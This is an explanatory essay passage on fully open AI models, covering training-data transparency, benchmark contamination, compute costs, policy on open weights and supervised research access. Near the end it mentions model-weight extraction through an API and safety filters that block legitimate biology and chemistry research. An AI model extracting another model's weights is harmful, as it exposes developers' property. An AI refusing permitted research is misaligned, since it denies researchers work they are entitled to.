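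When a model's training data is public, researchers can investigate whether the model worked something out or had read it. Many drug names have endings that show the type of drug, such as "-olol" for beta blockers. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how far language models rely on these endings, counted how often each drug appeared in Olmo 3's training text and found that some never did. If a model describes a drug that it has never read about, it is probably guessing from the name.

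The same data can show whether a model saw its test questions during training, something no company in the Transparency Index adequately reported. *Gaperon* (2025) estimates that 24 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, appear word for word in Olmo 2's training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 also did better on those questions than on the rest, by 10.9 points in science and technical subjects and 14.2 in the humanities. The questions may be easier, or Llama may have seen them too. Outside researchers can't check because Meta has not published Llama's training data.

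Ai2 then wrote a program to remove test questions from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), by another group, searched samples of the new model's data and found that paraphrased copies of test questions can also inflate scores, and that a search for exact matches would miss them. This is how open science usually works, with outsiders finding a fault, the makers responding, and other outsiders checking the repair.

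Olmo is one of several fully open projects. The table gives figures for models released in autumn 2025.

| Model | Maker | Size in weights | Computing used | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center | 70 billion | About 90 days on 4,096 processors | Swiss public funds |
| Marin | A project begun at Stanford University | 32 billion | Donated processor time | Google, for the computing |
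| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 32 billion | About 56 days on 1,024 processors | Ai2's donors, with support from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia |

If a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, the computing for Olmo 3, which used 1,024 processors for 56 days, comes to about $2.75 million, and the computing for Apertus comes to nearly $18 million. Neither figure includes salaries, data preparation, or failed experiments. A large research grant could cover Olmo's computing, but few universities have that many processors. In 2024 NTIA put leading universities' holdings of Nvidia's H100 processors in the hundreds.

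The makers add different things to the usual release. Marin's researchers run their experiments in public, including the ones that fail, which shares some of the practical knowledge that usually passes only between colleagues. Apertus's Swiss developers removed text from their training data if the website it came from had since asked AI companies not to collect it. Published training data is still hard to read because there is so much of it. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a searchable index of Apertus's training text, built on a supercomputer, that covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens.

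Fully open models are well behind the leaders. Lambert's October 2026 list of the main ones ends with Olmo 3, from November 2025, while Mozilla found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed leaders by only about four months. Moonshot's K3 has about 87 times as many weights as Olmo 3. Few people use the fully open models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reported that a small Llama model had 6 million downloads in May 2025, while a similar Olmo model had 29,000.

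The gap matters less for research than for business. The typical open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' sample had 8 billion weights, so most academics were working on models smaller than Olmo 3's largest. A laboratory would need about twenty H100 processors just to hold K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. Researchers can use small models to study how training shapes a model, much as biologists use mice to study human disease, but small models are a poor way to find out what the strongest models can do or whether they are safe.

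### Whether releasing weights leads to more research

Outside researchers have clearly done studies with released models that they could not have done otherwise. The amount of research the releases added is much harder to estimate. For language models, none of the evidence has a credible comparison group.

*Position* (2025) argues that leading laboratories should have to release small versions of their best models, and it calls Meta's LLaMA release a natural experiment. It reports about 15,800 citations to the original LLaMA paper, more than 7 million downloads of the most popular version, and more than 60 safety studies that used models based on LLaMA. LLaMA was widely used, but some of its users would have worked on another model if Meta had kept the weights private. ChatGPT had also appeared three months earlier and was drawing researchers into the field, so a rise in activity after the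 release is weak evidence of LLaMA's effect. The paper also says Meta reported no measurable loss of API revenue, but Meta was hardly selling API access at the time.

A better study would use difference-in-differences, as Murray and colleagues did with the mice. Companies could make this easy with retired models, which no longer bring in sales. A company could publish the weights of a randomly chosen half of its retired models, and economists could then compare how research on the two halves changed. They would also need to count everything the same laboratories published, to see whether the release led to more research or just moved researchers from one model to another.

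Until someone does this, the mouse agreements are a useful guide, although applying them to AI is an inference. Basic research increased after Cre-lox mice became easier to get, and applied research increased after DuPont's commercial claims on Onco mice ended. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing weights should mostly help people who want to understand models, while looser commercial terms should mostly help people who want to build with them. License terms probably matter less for language models than they did for mice, because a developer who dislikes one model's license can usually switch to a model with a better one.

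### The case against release, and supervised access

Releasing weights also creates risks for people who don't study them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the main ones before the US government took a position on releasing weights. The developer cannot recall a released model or see who is using it. Criminals can use it for scams or hacking, and rival governments get a trained model without paying for the training.

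The NTIA gave the government's answer in July 2024. It looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. It concluded that restrictions were not needed "right now," as Fortune (2024) put it, and recommended that the government keep watching the evidence. The NTIA also thought that open weights would do less for research if scientists lacked computing power and training data, and that relying on free models might weaken the incentive to pay for expensive research.

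Two facts behind that debate have changed since 2024. Open models are now much more capable and closer to the best closed ones, so releasing one could add more danger. Open models are also no longer mostly American. CSET had seen an advantage in the open ecosystem being mainly in the United States and allied countries. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

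American officials have considered restricting Chinese open models several times but have not done so. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against the models in 2025 and that officials who opposed regulation blocked them. In summer 2026, according to The Decoder, the administration discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but backed off after Silicon Valley objected. The White House's AI framework then left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (August 5).

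Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, open or closed, for dangerous abilities before it can enter the American market. For open-weight models, the tests would have to come before release.

Most of these dangers come from giving the weights to everyone, but scientists only need to experiment on them. That is the argument for supervised access, in which researchers experiment on weights that stay on someone else's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, already works this way. A researcher sends it a program, and the service runs it inside a large model and returns the results. The service hosts open-weight models, so at present it saves researchers the cost of the hardware. A company could use similar software to let outsiders examine a closed model.

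Companies have reason to limit access to their models because, as Miller and colleagues point out, fuller access exposes more of their intellectual property. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that this risk is real by recovering the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the ordinary API for less than $20. Safety filters also hinder outside research by blocking some legitimate work in biology and chemistry. Dong and colleagues say that only large corporations can get models without these filters, although researchers have proposed exemptions for people the companies have vetted.

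Supervised access also lets the owner decide who gets in. A company might turn away a critic or close the program when the results are embarrassing. A neutral host would reduce that risk, as the Jackson Laboratory did by supplying DuPont's mice to any academic who accepted the standard terms. The host could also keep retired models available cheaply by storing the weights and loading them only when somebody needed to repeat an old experiment. The company would still have to trust the host to protect its weights from theft.
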